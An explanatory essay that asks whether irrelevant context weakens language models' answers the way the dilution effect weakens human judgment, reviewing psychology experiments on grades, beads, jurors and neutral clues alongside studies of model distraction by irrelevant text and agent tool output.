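# Does irrelevant context weaken the judgment of language models as it weakens human judgment?

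## What is being compared, and what would count as the same effect

The dilution effect is people's tendency to draw weaker conclusions from good evidence when it comes with useless details. Psychologists have reported it since the 1970s. Irrelevant text around a question also changes the answers that language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, give, and often makes them worse. Some researchers call both effects "dilution", but that doesn't show that people and models go wrong in the same way.

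Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student named Robert. Some participants learned only how long Robert studied, either 31 hours a week or 3. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, described himself as cheerful and had never dated one person for longer than two months. Everyone knew that the average at Berkeley was about 3.0. Participants who had only the study hours placed Robert about 0.58 grade points away from that average. Those who had the trivia as well placed him about 0.32 points away. (Both figures come from people who did not expect to explain their predictions to anyone.)

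In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" with "Computers are useful" in front of it. A language model continues a sentence by computing a score, or logit, for every word that could come next and converting the scores into probabilities. Adding the remark about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. If every other score had stayed the same, that would cut the odds on Berlin to about a third of what they were.

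In both cases, irrelevant words reduced the support for a well-founded answer. But the people judging Robert shifted their judgments toward an average, and a model naming Germany's capital cannot do the same because capitals have no average.

### Evidence that should move a judgment and evidence that should not

Information is diagnostic if it is more probable when one answer is true than when another is. It is nondiagnostic if it is equally probable whichever answer is true. The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference: it is the probability of the evidence if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then takes a simple form:

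odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Psychologists often test people on this rule with boxes of beads. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes the task. In box A 70% of the beads are white, in box B 30% are white, and the rest are red. An experimenter picks a box out of sight, then draws beads from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Suppose the two boxes are equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. A white bead has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, in favor of box A. Drawing two white beads multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice, which gives 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1. That is an 84% probability that the beads came from box A.

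Now the experimenter draws one more white bead and then a red one. From box A this pair has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. From box B it has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.21. The ratio is 1, the odds stay at 5.4 to 1, and they would stay there after a hundred such pairs. (People in the original experiment lowered their estimates with each one.)

A single red bead, by contrast, has a ratio of 3/7 and should lower the probability of box A from 84% to 70%. So moving a judgment toward the middle is not always a mistake. One group of participants in Tetlock and Boettger's study had a reason for making predictions very close to the average, because they were given conflicting facts, such as long study hours and a dislike of most courses.

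The ratio for beads can be computed from the contents of the boxes, but nobody can compute one for Robert's tennis. Tetlock and Boettger relied on ratings, and kept a detail as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of a separate group of students considered it worthless for predicting grades. They also checked that raters did not take the details as signs of an average student, because such signs would give people a good reason to predict an average grade. These ratings still measure only what people consider relevant. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, avoided this problem by telling participants exactly how probable each clue was under either answer.

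For models, irrelevant context may also change which prediction is correct. Kukreja and colleagues worked with base models, which are trained to predict how a text continues. The usefulness of computers has no bearing on which city is Germany's capital, but a text that jumps from one subject to the other is strange and might well continue strangely. Some loss of probability for "Berlin" could then be a fair prediction about the text, even though it would be a poor judgment about Germany. This explanation is less likely to apply when developers have trained the model to answer questions.

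### What fills a model's context

A model's answer depends on its parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and on its context. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer, including instructions, documents, tool results and earlier conversation. Engineers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes the whole context to compute its answer, including any irrelevant sentences that a filter hasn't removed.

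Chatbot users see their question and the answer, but the model now rarely receives only the question, as Kukreja and colleagues point out. Many systems first search a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and paste the best matches into the context. How closely a passage resembles the question is only a rough guide to how useful it is. According to *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), applications that gather material this way often accumulate more than 100,000 tokens before the final answer, and some of the material is on topic but misleading.

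Tools add still more text to the context. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model issues a command, such as opening a file, the surrounding software adds the output to the context, and the model issues the next command. Much of this output is clutter. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) gives examples such as the lines that a build program prints whenever it enters or leaves a folder, repeated copies of the same code, and files that the agent opened while looking for a fault that was elsewhere. In the runs behind *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later used only 27% of the tokens that tools had returned. They never used 36% of the outputs, yet all the output stayed in the context until the run ended. The researchers counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path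 or a number, so they may have missed lines that affected the agent's work in other ways. Even so, the waste is large enough to explain the interest in context minimization, which means giving a model only the text its task needs.

Unused text is not always nondiagnostic in the strict sense. A file without a fault in it is evidence that the fault lies somewhere else. A second copy of that file adds nothing to the first. Kukreja and colleagues sort context into five kinds and show how each kind changed the score of "Berlin" in their example:

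| Kind of context | Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (asserts a wrong answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (the same kind of fact about another country) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
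| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

The longer remark about computers lowered the score of the right answer nearly as much as the false statement about Munich did. The sentence about Paris has no bearing on which city is Germany's capital, but it raised the score of the right answer, probably because it gave the model an example of the kind of sentence to complete. Nondiagnostic text can therefore raise or lower the score of the right answer.

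### Why lower accuracy does not show dilution

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) uses "context dilution" to name an accuracy test. It placed a multiple-choice question between two blocks of 10 or 30 irrelevant sentences each and measured how often three models answered correctly. This test can reveal distraction, meaning any loss of accuracy that irrelevant text causes, but it cannot show that the models' judgments moved toward a neutral value.

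In the bead-box example, someone whose estimate for box A falls from 84% to 60% has diluted the evidence badly but still picks the right box, so the number of right answers doesn't change. Accuracy can also fall without dilution. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 95% on each of ten two-option questions, and irrelevant text leaves nine of these unchanged but drops the tenth to 5%. Accuracy falls because of one prediction flip, a change from right to wrong on a single question. The average probability falls from 95% to 86%, which looks like mild dilution even though none of the ten probabilities is near 50%.

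Averages can mislead about people too. Albertazzi and colleagues found that participants often reset their estimate to exactly 50% after a nondiagnostic clue, however far from 50% it had been, while others did not change theirs. Averaging these responses shows a moderate shift toward 50% that few participants made.

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the direction of a model's errors. Each question presents two short patient descriptions, both with facts missing. In one, the known facts settle the result of a clinical scoring rule whatever the missing facts are, but in the other they do not. The model has to pick the description that contains enough information. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B chose wrongly on 34% of the pairs. Errors rose to 54% when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a drug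 allergy, to the sufficient description, and fell to 18% when they added it to the insufficient one.

The mean of those two figures is 36%, close to the starting point. An experimenter who added such sentences at random and counted mistakes would have concluded that they were harmless. Watanabe and colleagues instead subtract one error rate from the other and call the result attraction. It is near zero when the added text harms both sides equally, as noise would. Here it was about −36 percentage points, so the description with the useless sentence looked less sufficient. That is closer to dilution than any fall in accuracy, but a forced choice between two patients still does not show how far the judgment of either one moved toward neutral.

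### Five tests of sameness

The effect is defined partly by its direction. Nondiagnostic text should move a judgment toward its neutral value, which is 50% for two equally likely boxes and 3.0 for Robert's grades. Testing models for this requires questions with a comparable midpoint, or at least a fixed set of options over which probability can spread. A lower probability for "Berlin" is not enough to show the effect, since the lost probability might all go to one wrong city.

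The movement should also be symmetrical, so useless details should lower the forecast for a hard-working Robert and raise it for an idle one. If they only made people gloomier, they would lower both forecasts. Across Tetlock and Boettger's whole experiment, predictions were 0.42 points above the average for the student who studied a lot and 0.41 below it for the one who studied little, and the effect of the added details did not differ significantly between the two. A model that generally leaned toward "no", or toward the first option on a list, would fail this test even if half of its results looked like dilution.

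Another test is whether more useless items move the judgment further. One old explanation of dilution is that people average the strength of the items when they should add it up. If one strong item is worth 1 and useless items are worth 0, the average drops to 1/2 after one useless item, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three, so the first useless items lower it the most. *The First Drop of Ink* shows a curve of roughly this shape for models, whose performance falls steeply at first and then levels off. However, the added documents were misleading, and the curve measures performance, not how far a judgment moved. Watanabe and colleagues used irrelevant text and found that larger amounts produced a larger shift when models answered without reasoning. The shift could still be a context-length effect, a change caused by the amount of text regardless of its content.

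Warning people that some information may be irrelevant may reduce dilution. *The dilution effect* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017) explains that participants may assume an experimenter who mentions Robert's tennis does so for a reason. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005), the dilution disappeared when that assumption was called into question. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) examines whether distinguishing relevant from irrelevant information removes the effect. Kemmelmeier later rejected the conversational explanation, partly because dilution also occurs in accounting audits, where the other party may be trying to deceive. The equivalent warning for a model is an instruction that some of the text may be irrelevant. A model may have learned from human writing to expect that people mention things for a reason, and if so, the instruction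 should reduce dilution.

The last test is how more thought changes the effect. Tetlock and Boettger told some participants to expect an interview about their judgments. These participants formed more complex impressions of Robert and showed more dilution. One inferred from his cheerfulness that he was superficial and would do badly. With models, experimenters can vary the reasoning effort, which is how much intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. When Watanabe and colleagues switched reasoning on for Qwen3.5-27B, the 36-point gap shrank to 10 points. People and models therefore seem to differ on this test, although preparing for an interview and writing out intermediate steps are rather different ways of thinking harder.

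Direction and symmetry are relevant to whether the same effect occurs in people and models. The other three are more relevant to whether it has the same cause, which could easily differ even if the outcome is the same.

Researchers disagree about whether the dilution effect occurs in people and what causes it. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grade task with 796 people and did not find the effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, attribute it to details that make a person a poorer fit for a category. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, people judged the mixed evidence accurately but overrated the good evidence when they saw it alone. One view of models is that they dilute evidence much as people do, and another is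 that irrelevant text causes them to err in different ways. There is also a practical dispute over whether giving a model less context makes it safer or only replaces one kind of error with another.

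## The case that people dilute good evidence

The best-known evidence for dilution comes from experiments that Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published in 1981 and Zukier published in 1982. In one of them, people predicted a student's grades from the hours spent studying, and they moderated their predictions, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned useless facts such as how many plants the student kept. Tetlock and Boettger modeled their task about Robert on this experiment.

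*Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members* (Fein and Hilton, 1992) describes a result from the 1981 paper in which the evidence was a stereotype. People expected an engineering student to withstand stronger electric shocks than a music student. The gap between these predictions shrank when people also learned something irrelevant, such as that the student was Catholic. Someone who already believed that engineers tolerate shocks well would have no reason to doubt it on learning that the student was Catholic, even though relying less on a stereotype may seem like a good thing.

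These results count as dilution only if the added facts are useless. Tetlock and Boettger modeled their check on the 1981 one. They gave 45 students a list of 50 facts and asked them to mark each with a plus if it suggested a very high grade average, a minus if it suggested a very low one, and a zero if it was worthless. Facts that are worthless separately might still be informative together, so Tetlock and Boettger borrowed a second check from Zukier's 1982 experiments. They showed the chosen facts together to 15 more students, who still saw no sign of high or low grades.

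Dilution may also affect decisions outside the laboratory. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, suspected that it helps explain why unstructured interviews predict performance so poorly. An interviewer who already has good information, such as a student's earlier grades, may give it less weight after half an hour of conversation.

### Resemblance to a type

Nisbett and Zukier explained the effect by proposing that people judge likelihood by resemblance. To estimate how likely a student is to get poor grades, for example, people consider how much the student resembles a typical student with poor grades. Shared features increase the resemblance, and features that do not match reduce it. A student who studies 3 hours a week fits the type well, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants fits it less well, because those details are not part of the type.

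Suppose each shared feature adds 1 point of resemblance and each unmatched feature subtracts 0.1. The student described only by study hours scores 1, and adding four useless details lowers the score to 0.6. The same subtraction applies to a student who studies 31 hours and resembles the type with excellent grades, so the explanation predicts less extreme forecasts for both students.

This account doesn't fully explain why the forecast moves to the middle. Tennis and plants aren't part of the picture of an average student either, so they should reduce the resemblance to that picture too. Fein and Hilton offer two possible explanations. Some people may decide that neither the type nor the new details help, and fall back on a neutral answer. Others may read their own meaning into the details, which makes the person seem better to some and worse to others. If their first judgments were already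 extreme, this noise will pull the group's average toward the middle, even though no one has deliberately become more cautious.

Fein and Hilton measured resemblance, which Nisbett, Zukier and other early researchers had proposed as the explanation but had not measured. They asked Democrats and Republicans whether they would vote for a candidate of one party or the other, and added details about the candidate that had no bearing on the vote. Some details were useful for many other judgments about people, as a person's relationship with their parents might be. Others, such as the purchase of a notebook before a first class, were useful for almost none. Voters relied less on their opinion of the party when they read details of the first kind. Those details also made the candidate seem less typical of the party, and the less typical the candidate seemed, the weaker the link between party and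 vote became.

That supports the resemblance account, although the last step is a correlation. The effect also has limits. In three earlier studies by the same researchers, plainly irrelevant details did very little to dilute a stereotype. The details that did dilute it were ones that people normally have good reason to notice.

### What the bead experiments found

Beads leave less room for private meanings, and the right answer can be calculated. In the task with two boxes, two white beads should take the probability of box A to 84%, and mixed pairs of one white and one red should leave it there. Shanteau ran this experiment in 1975, and Hotaling and colleagues give the average estimates:

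| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability of box A | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64.0% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 60.6% |

The first estimate was already too low. People are usually too cautious in tasks like this one, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. The mixed pairs then moved their estimates further from the right answer.

A mixed pair, though, consists of two informative beads that cancel, unlike a single useless bead, and a person can make a mistake when combining them. In both of Shanteau's mixed pairs the red bead came second, so anyone who gave extra weight to the latest bead would have lowered their estimate without treating useless evidence as informative. People may also have answered a different question. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, cites several studies in which people asked for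 the probability of a box gave answers that looked more like estimates of the proportion of each color. The proportion of white beads in Shanteau's sequence fell from 100% to 75% to 67%, so an estimate of it should have fallen too.

A cleaner test uses neutral evidence, which is equally probable under either hypothesis. Troutman and Shanteau reported in 1977 that neutral samples of beads also shifted people's judgments toward 50%. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that the experimenters chose those samples in advance instead of drawing them at random. LaBella and Koehler later found that people who revised their estimates step by step largely ignored neutral evidence, so the older bead results are suggestive but not decisive.

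### Averaging evidence instead of adding it

The most general explanation of dilution is that people average evidence when they should add it up. It works for beads, which have no type to resemble. Shanteau proposed that a judgment made after several items follows this formula, which Lopes sets out:

judgment = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the value of one item on the response scale, and each w is the weight the person gives it. The first term stands for the neutral impression people have before they see any evidence, which is 0.5 when there are two equally likely boxes. The weights must add up to 1, so a new item can only gain weight if the others lose some. A useless item has a value of 0.5, so any weight above zero pulls the judgment toward 0.5.

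Shanteau's numbers show how this works. Let the two white beads together have a value of 0.9, let each mixed pair have a value of 0.5, and give everything equal weight, including the neutral starting impression:

- After the white pair: (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70
- After one mixed pair: (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.63
- After two mixed pairs: (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.60

The real estimates were 0.69, 0.64 and 0.61. The value of 0.9 is simply the one that roughly reproduces the first estimate, but the other two then come out within a percentage point. (Three averages are easy to fit, so this illustrates the model more than it tests it.)

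Bayes' rule multiplies odds by likelihood ratios, which is the same as adding their logarithms. A likelihood ratio of 1 has a logarithm of 0, which leaves a sum unchanged but pulls an average toward 0. *The paradox of argument strength* explains how the same difference affects persuasion. People who add up arguments treat each one separately, so a weak argument for a policy should still make the policy slightly more attractive to them, while for people who average, it can make the policy less attractive.

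Lopes saw that this leads to a sharper test. If people average, then weak evidence for a conclusion should lower their confidence in it when it follows strong evidence for the same conclusion. Under Bayes' rule, that can never happen. In the second of two experiments, 39 students played a machinist diagnosing a milling machine with one of two possible faults, which made about 75% of its parts either too large or too small. The students saw a sample of ten parts and rated how strongly they believed the machine had one fault or the other. They then saw ten more parts from the same machine and revised their rating.

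Suppose a first sample has nine large parts and one small, and a second has six large and four small. Each large part multiplies the odds of the first fault by 3 and each small part divides them by 3, so the second sample should multiply the odds by 9. But students moved their rating in the right direction only 25% of the time when the weaker of two samples came second, compared with 92% when the stronger one did. The first experiment had a similar result.

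This is a better argument for averaging than the bead data, because the students erred in a direction that the rival theory rules out. But they may have been estimating the proportion of large parts, for which averaging would be quite sensible. Their first ratings were very close to the proportions they had just seen. After nine large parts out of ten, the average rating was 0.91, when the correct probability was above 0.999.

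People can average evidence without doing arithmetic. Lopes suggests that they move their current judgment part of the way toward the value of whatever they saw last, so a neutral item moves them toward neutral. This method also makes people forget how strong the earlier evidence was. When students saw a sample with one large part in ten and then a sample with eight in ten, they raised their probability of the "too large" fault from 0.09 to 0.59. The two samples together contained 9 large parts and 11 small ones, which puts the correct probability at 0.10.

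An experiment by Eils, Seaver and Edwards in 1977, which Lopes also describes, made use of this habit. One group rated how certain the evidence made them in total, and another rated how certain it made them on average. The researchers converted both groups' ratings into odds, and the second group's odds were closer to the correct ones. People seem to be better at averaging, so it can help to ask them for an average and have someone else do the multiplying.

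The effect also occurs without numbers or stories. In *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015), 19 students decided which of two families a face belonged to. The researchers blended the top and bottom halves of the faces separately, so that one half could resemble a family strongly and the other only weakly. When the halves were slightly misaligned, students did worse with a strong half and a weak half than with the strong half alone, even though both halves favored the same family. When the halves were aligned, students did better with two weak halves than with one. The researchers think that people combine the halves of a normal face automatically and nearly optimally, but switch back and forth between the halves of a split one, which amounts to averaging.

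In their model, if one half has a 0.55 chance of pointing to the right family and the other a 0.75 chance, switching between them gives an average of 0.65, which is worse than relying on the better half. Combining them by Bayes' rule gives 0.79 (the paper prints 0.81). The sample was small, the researchers chose the key comparison after seeing the data, and a weak half is still slightly diagnostic. But the evidence was a picture, so nobody could have told the students anything misleading.

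Truly nondiagnostic information also affects simple choices. In the experiments reported in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, people became slower, less accurate, and steadily less confident as the amount of it increased, for easy decisions as well as hard ones. However, when they also had to rate their confidence, they were not most accurate with no useless information.

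### Jurors and witnesses

Courts are an obvious place to look for dilution, since jurors hear a great deal that has no bearing on guilt. In two experiments from 1998, people acted as jurors and answered on a scale with no marked midpoint, so nothing on it suggested a neutral answer. In the first experiment, irrelevant information about the defendant's character changed people's attitude toward the defendant but did not dilute their judgments of guilt.

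The cases in that experiment contained more diagnostic evidence than those in earlier studies of dilution. The researchers therefore varied the amount of evidence in the second experiment, and found dilution only when there was little of it. Averaging could explain this. If each piece of good evidence is worth 1 and a useless fact is worth 0, adding one useless fact to a single good piece cuts the average from 1 to 0.5. Adding it to nine good pieces cuts the average only to 0.9, a drop that is easy to miss in an experiment. So the standard demonstrations, which often set one strong fact against several useless ones, probably show the effect near its largest.

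Madsen and colleagues tested dilution with a shortened version of a real case from Paris, in which a man named Siem was accused of an assault that led to a death. After they excluded people who rushed, 185 online participants remained. Everyone first estimated how likely it was that Siem had committed the assault, then read that he had repeatedly threatened the victim. Half also read that he took long strides and liked brightly colored clothes.

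When the text named no source for these statements, the threats alone raised the average estimate by 9.3 percentage points, but the threats and the useless details together raised it by only 4.8. When witnesses made the statements, the threats alone raised it by 7.4 points, and the two together lowered it by 1.4. The researchers designed the study to answer the objection that participants trust an experimenter to mention only what matters, and the results weaken that objection.

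These figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. In the version without witnesses, both groups ended at almost the same estimate, 69.9% and 69.2%. The group with the useless details rose less because it happened to start higher. In the version with witnesses, an unreliable witness reported the useless details and a reliable one reported the threats, so some participants may have reacted to the witness's unreliability rather than to the details themselves.

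### An experiment with known probabilities

The strongest recent evidence comes from a preregistered experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, which means that they published their plan before collecting the data. The 379 participants, who knew how probable each kind of clue was, came to a laboratory at the University of Siena and did one of three versions of the same task:

- In Story, they investigated thefts in a small town with two suspects. Some clues named one of the suspects, and others described the investigation without naming either.
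- In Story No Info, they read the same story, but a message that there was no new information replaced each clue that named neither suspect.
- In Urn, they worked out which of two urns a series of balls came from. Two colors were informative, and white balls were equally common in both urns.

In each of ten rounds, the clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the right answer, a 30% chance of pointing to the wrong answer and a 25% chance of being useless. A clue that names a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, in favor of that suspect's guilt. A useless clue is equally likely whichever suspect is guilty, so its ratio is 0.25/0.25, or 1. Each white ball in Urn is a single useless item, unlike Shanteau's mixed pairs.

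After every clue, participants gave the probability of each answer on a slider, and they earned more money the closer they were to the truth. The slider had no starting position that could have suggested an answer. The screen also reminded them of all the earlier clues, so they had no need to remember them. Bayes' rule says that they should never have moved the slider after a useless clue, but they often did:

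| After a useless clue | Story | Urn | Story No Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their estimate | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of the change, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| Share of people whose answers best fit a rule of resetting to 0.5 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| Share of people whose answers best fit a rule of no change | 46.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% |

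(The last two rows leave out people who seemed to jump to complete certainty after every useful clue.)

People changed their estimates in 61.7% of cases even when told there was nothing new. Much of the movement must therefore come from second thoughts or imprecise use of the slider, and without the Story No Info group it would have looked like a response to useless clues. The size of the changes is better evidence that useless clues have an effect. Changes were nearly three times as large when people read a useless clue as when they read that there was none, although the two carry the same information. People in all three groups revised their estimates about equally often after useful clues, so the Story group was not just more inclined to revise in general.

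Unlike the average size of a change, the resets to exactly 0.5 show whether people moved toward the neutral value. When one suspect was ahead by one to four clues, these resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more common in Story than in Story No Info. The difference in resets between Story and Urn was not statistically significant at any level of evidence, so the harm from useless clues is more certain than any added harm from a narrative.

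### How a reset differs from gradual dilution

A reset moves a judgment toward the neutral value, so it counts as dilution, but it discards the old evidence, whereas the averaging model predicts that people only give that evidence less weight. Suppose that one suspect is ahead by three clues. The odds of that suspect's guilt are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. After a useless clue, a person who averages might go down to 70%, and one more useful clue against the same suspect would bring them back to about 78%. A person who resets goes down to 50%, and the same useful clue takes them only to 60%.

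With averaging, each additional useless clue moves the estimate toward 50% by a smaller step than the last, whereas with a reset, the first useless clue has the full effect and later ones add nothing to it.

People's resets to 50% seem to last at least until the next clue, so they matter more than if people went back to their earlier view after one round. Albertazzi and colleagues looked at resets that were immediately followed by a useful clue. In Story, people's next answers were on average 18.9 percentage points away from where a return to their old estimate would have put them, in the direction of a fresh start. They were only 3.8 points from what a fresh start at 50% would produce, which is within the margin of error. The results in Urn were similar.

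Nobody knows why people choose exactly 0.5. Random error would scatter the answers. The middle of the slider is probably not attractive in itself, because people almost never reset in Story No Info. A useless clue may make people doubt whether they understand the situation, including the probabilities they have been told. An answer of 0.5 would then appeal to them because it pays the same amount whichever suspect is guilty. The researchers did not measure such doubts, so this is a guess. If it is right, some people who reset were choosing a guaranteed payment and had not lost their old belief, but they would then have had reason to return to that belief when the next useful clue came.

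To estimate how much resets slow people down, the researchers simulated people who handle useful clues perfectly but reset as often as the participants did. They counted how many clues it took to become 95% sure of either answer. The median was 40 clues with no resets, 42 at the rate in Story No Info and 74 at the rate in Story. Resets add clues because they erase the most progress when a person is nearly sure. The estimates with resets assume that people would keep resetting at the same rate long after the experiment's ten rounds, which nobody has tested.

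## The case that human dilution is fragile or reasonable

In the standard demonstration of dilution, people predict a student's grades, but a large attempt to replicate the effect failed. In a preregistered experiment, Highhouse and colleagues gave 796 people a fact that pointed to either high or low grades. Some also read useless details, such as that the student described himself as cheerful. The details did not make their predictions detectably less extreme.

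Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Tetlock and Boettger's. If half the participants saw the details, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. In Tetlock and Boettger's study, the trivia about Robert moved predictions 0.26 grade points closer to the average. That shift would be as small as 0.2 standard deviations only if people's predictions had a standard deviation of 1.3 grade points, which is hardly plausible on a scale that ends at 4.0.

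Highhouse and colleagues also used several versions of the materials, a practice called stimulus sampling. An experiment with a single set of details can't show whether another set would have the same effect, none, or the opposite one. They conclude that the dilution effect "is not as robust as has been claimed" and that its importance for choosing job applicants is unclear.

### Useless details that strengthen a judgment

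Some evidence suggests that dilution depends heavily on the choice of details. In two experiments, Peters and Rothbart found that details with no predictive value could weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical the details were of the person's category. They think Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found dilution in 1981 because the details in that study happened to make people seem less typical of their category.

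Suppose people predict that an engineering student will withstand strong electric shocks. If people judge others by resemblance, learning that the student repairs old radios should make the prediction more extreme, because the hobby makes the student seem a more typical engineer, even though it has no obvious connection with pain. Learning that the student writes poetry should make the prediction less extreme. Dilution would then be only one possible result of adding irrelevant details, and there would be no reason to expect it on average from details picked at random. That could explain why Highhouse and colleagues found no effect on average, though it may also be that none of their details had any effect.

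Judging by typicality isn't always a mistake, either. If typical engineers withstand shocks better than unusual ones, then a detail that shows how typical an engineering student is is also evidence of how well that student withstands shocks. Raters who consider each detail without knowing the student's subject could easily miss its relevance.

The opposite of dilution, a rise in a probability judgment after nondiagnostic information, also occurs in tasks with no stereotypes. Albrecht, Jenny and colleagues (2021), in *The Similarity-Updating Model of Probability Judgment and Belief Revision*, call this the confirmation effect and report that researchers have observed it frequently. In their four experiments, people saw a sample of information and judged which of two options it came from. In the model they propose, a person first takes a weighted average of the old judgment and a judgment based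 on the new sample alone, then adjusts the result for confirmation, which also depends on similarity.

The same process can produce both effects. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's estimate is 0.80 and a new neutral sample by itself would imply 0.50. With equal weights, the average is 0.65. If the adjustment adds 0.05, the person ends at 0.70, which is dilution. If it adds 0.20, the person ends at 0.85, which is confirmation. The model described people's judgments better than two alternatives, one based on Bayes' rule and one that adds random noise to correct probabilities. It is also more flexible than simple averaging, which can't explain why a neutral item would make someone more confident.

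Other experiments have found that useless information can push judgments away from the middle. *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making* describes one by Busey and colleagues, in which people became more confident that they recognized a face, but no more accurate, when the picture was brighter at the test than when they had studied it. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kieren and Weber in which uninformative signals moved beliefs up or down depending on whether their tone was positive or negative. Useless items can evidently shift judgments in different directions, so an experimenter who tests only one kind may mistake its effect for a general rule.

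### People who ignore neutral evidence

The bead experiments avoid most of these problems, but their results conflict. Albertazzi and colleagues report that LaBella and Koehler used the same kind of task in 2004 as Troutman and Shanteau, but did not find dilution when people revised their estimates after each piece of evidence.

One possible explanation is that revising step by step protects people, since they can consider a useless item separately and dismiss it. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* proposes such a procedure to correct people's tendency to underuse good cues that appear next to poor ones. For example, people estimate a diamond's price by considering its weight in carats before its other features. But people in Shanteau's bead experiment gave an estimate after every two beads, and their estimates still drifted toward the middle.

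Differences between people may explain more of why results differ. In Albertazzi and colleagues' urn task, most participants seemed to ignore the white balls, but a minority returned to an estimate of 50%. A small sample could easily include very few of that minority, so that people appear on average to ignore neutral evidence, while another might include so many that everyone appears to dilute.

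Two groups of participants can also give different answers without any dilution. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on tasks with objectively correct answers. As usual, people rated a diagnostic item as stronger evidence when they saw it alone than when they saw it with a nondiagnostic one. But their ratings of the two items together were fairly accurate, while their ratings of the diagnostic item alone were too high.

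The explanation that best fit these results is that people make assumptions about features they can't see. Suppose an object has two features, and the visible one makes family A three times as likely as family B. Someone who assumes that the hidden feature also favors A might rate the evidence at five to one. When they learn that the hidden feature is neutral, they lower their rating to three to one, which is correct. An experimenter who didn't know the correct answer would conclude that the neutral feature had diluted the evidence.

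That is a serious problem for the grade task, which has no correct answer. If study hours predict grades only loosely, a forecast 0.58 points from the average may have been too extreme, and the trivia may have made it more accurate. This explanation doesn't work for Shanteau's bead task, where people's first estimates were too low.

### An irrelevant detail as a hint

Even where useless details do make people more cautious, the caution may be sensible. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research on how people explain things, describes the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice thought cooperative speakers follow. They say what they believe to be true, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and speak clearly. Because listeners expect this, they look for a meaning when a speaker seems to break a rule. For example, if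 a guest is asked about the food and says it was certainly healthy, they probably didn't enjoy it.

People expect speakers to mention only what is relevant, so participants who are told that Robert plays tennis may reasonably suspect that tennis has something to do with grades. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger tested this idea in 1996 by telling one group of participants that the information was a random selection of facts about the person, which meant that nobody had chosen to mention tennis for a reason. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the dilution effect disappeared for that group.

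Igou and Bless obtained a similar result with a product instead of a person in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*. Participants read a sales scenario with either good or bad information about the product, and liked it better when the information was good. Adding useless information narrowed this difference, except among the half of participants who had read beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. Igou and Bless claim only that the rules of conversation cause part of the effect.

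But assuming that a detail is relevant does not by itself justify a more moderate judgment. Suppose good evidence has brought someone to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. They then hear a detail that they take to be a hint, but they cannot tell which way it points. If it is as likely to double the odds as to halve them, the two possibilities cancel, and the estimate should stay at 80%.

The average would also hardly move if half the people in a group read the hint one way and half the other. Starting from 80%, those who doubled the odds would go to 89% and those who halved them to 67%, for an average of 78%. Mistaken guesses about what the experimenter means can therefore produce some dilution, but not much unless people take the hints to be very strong.

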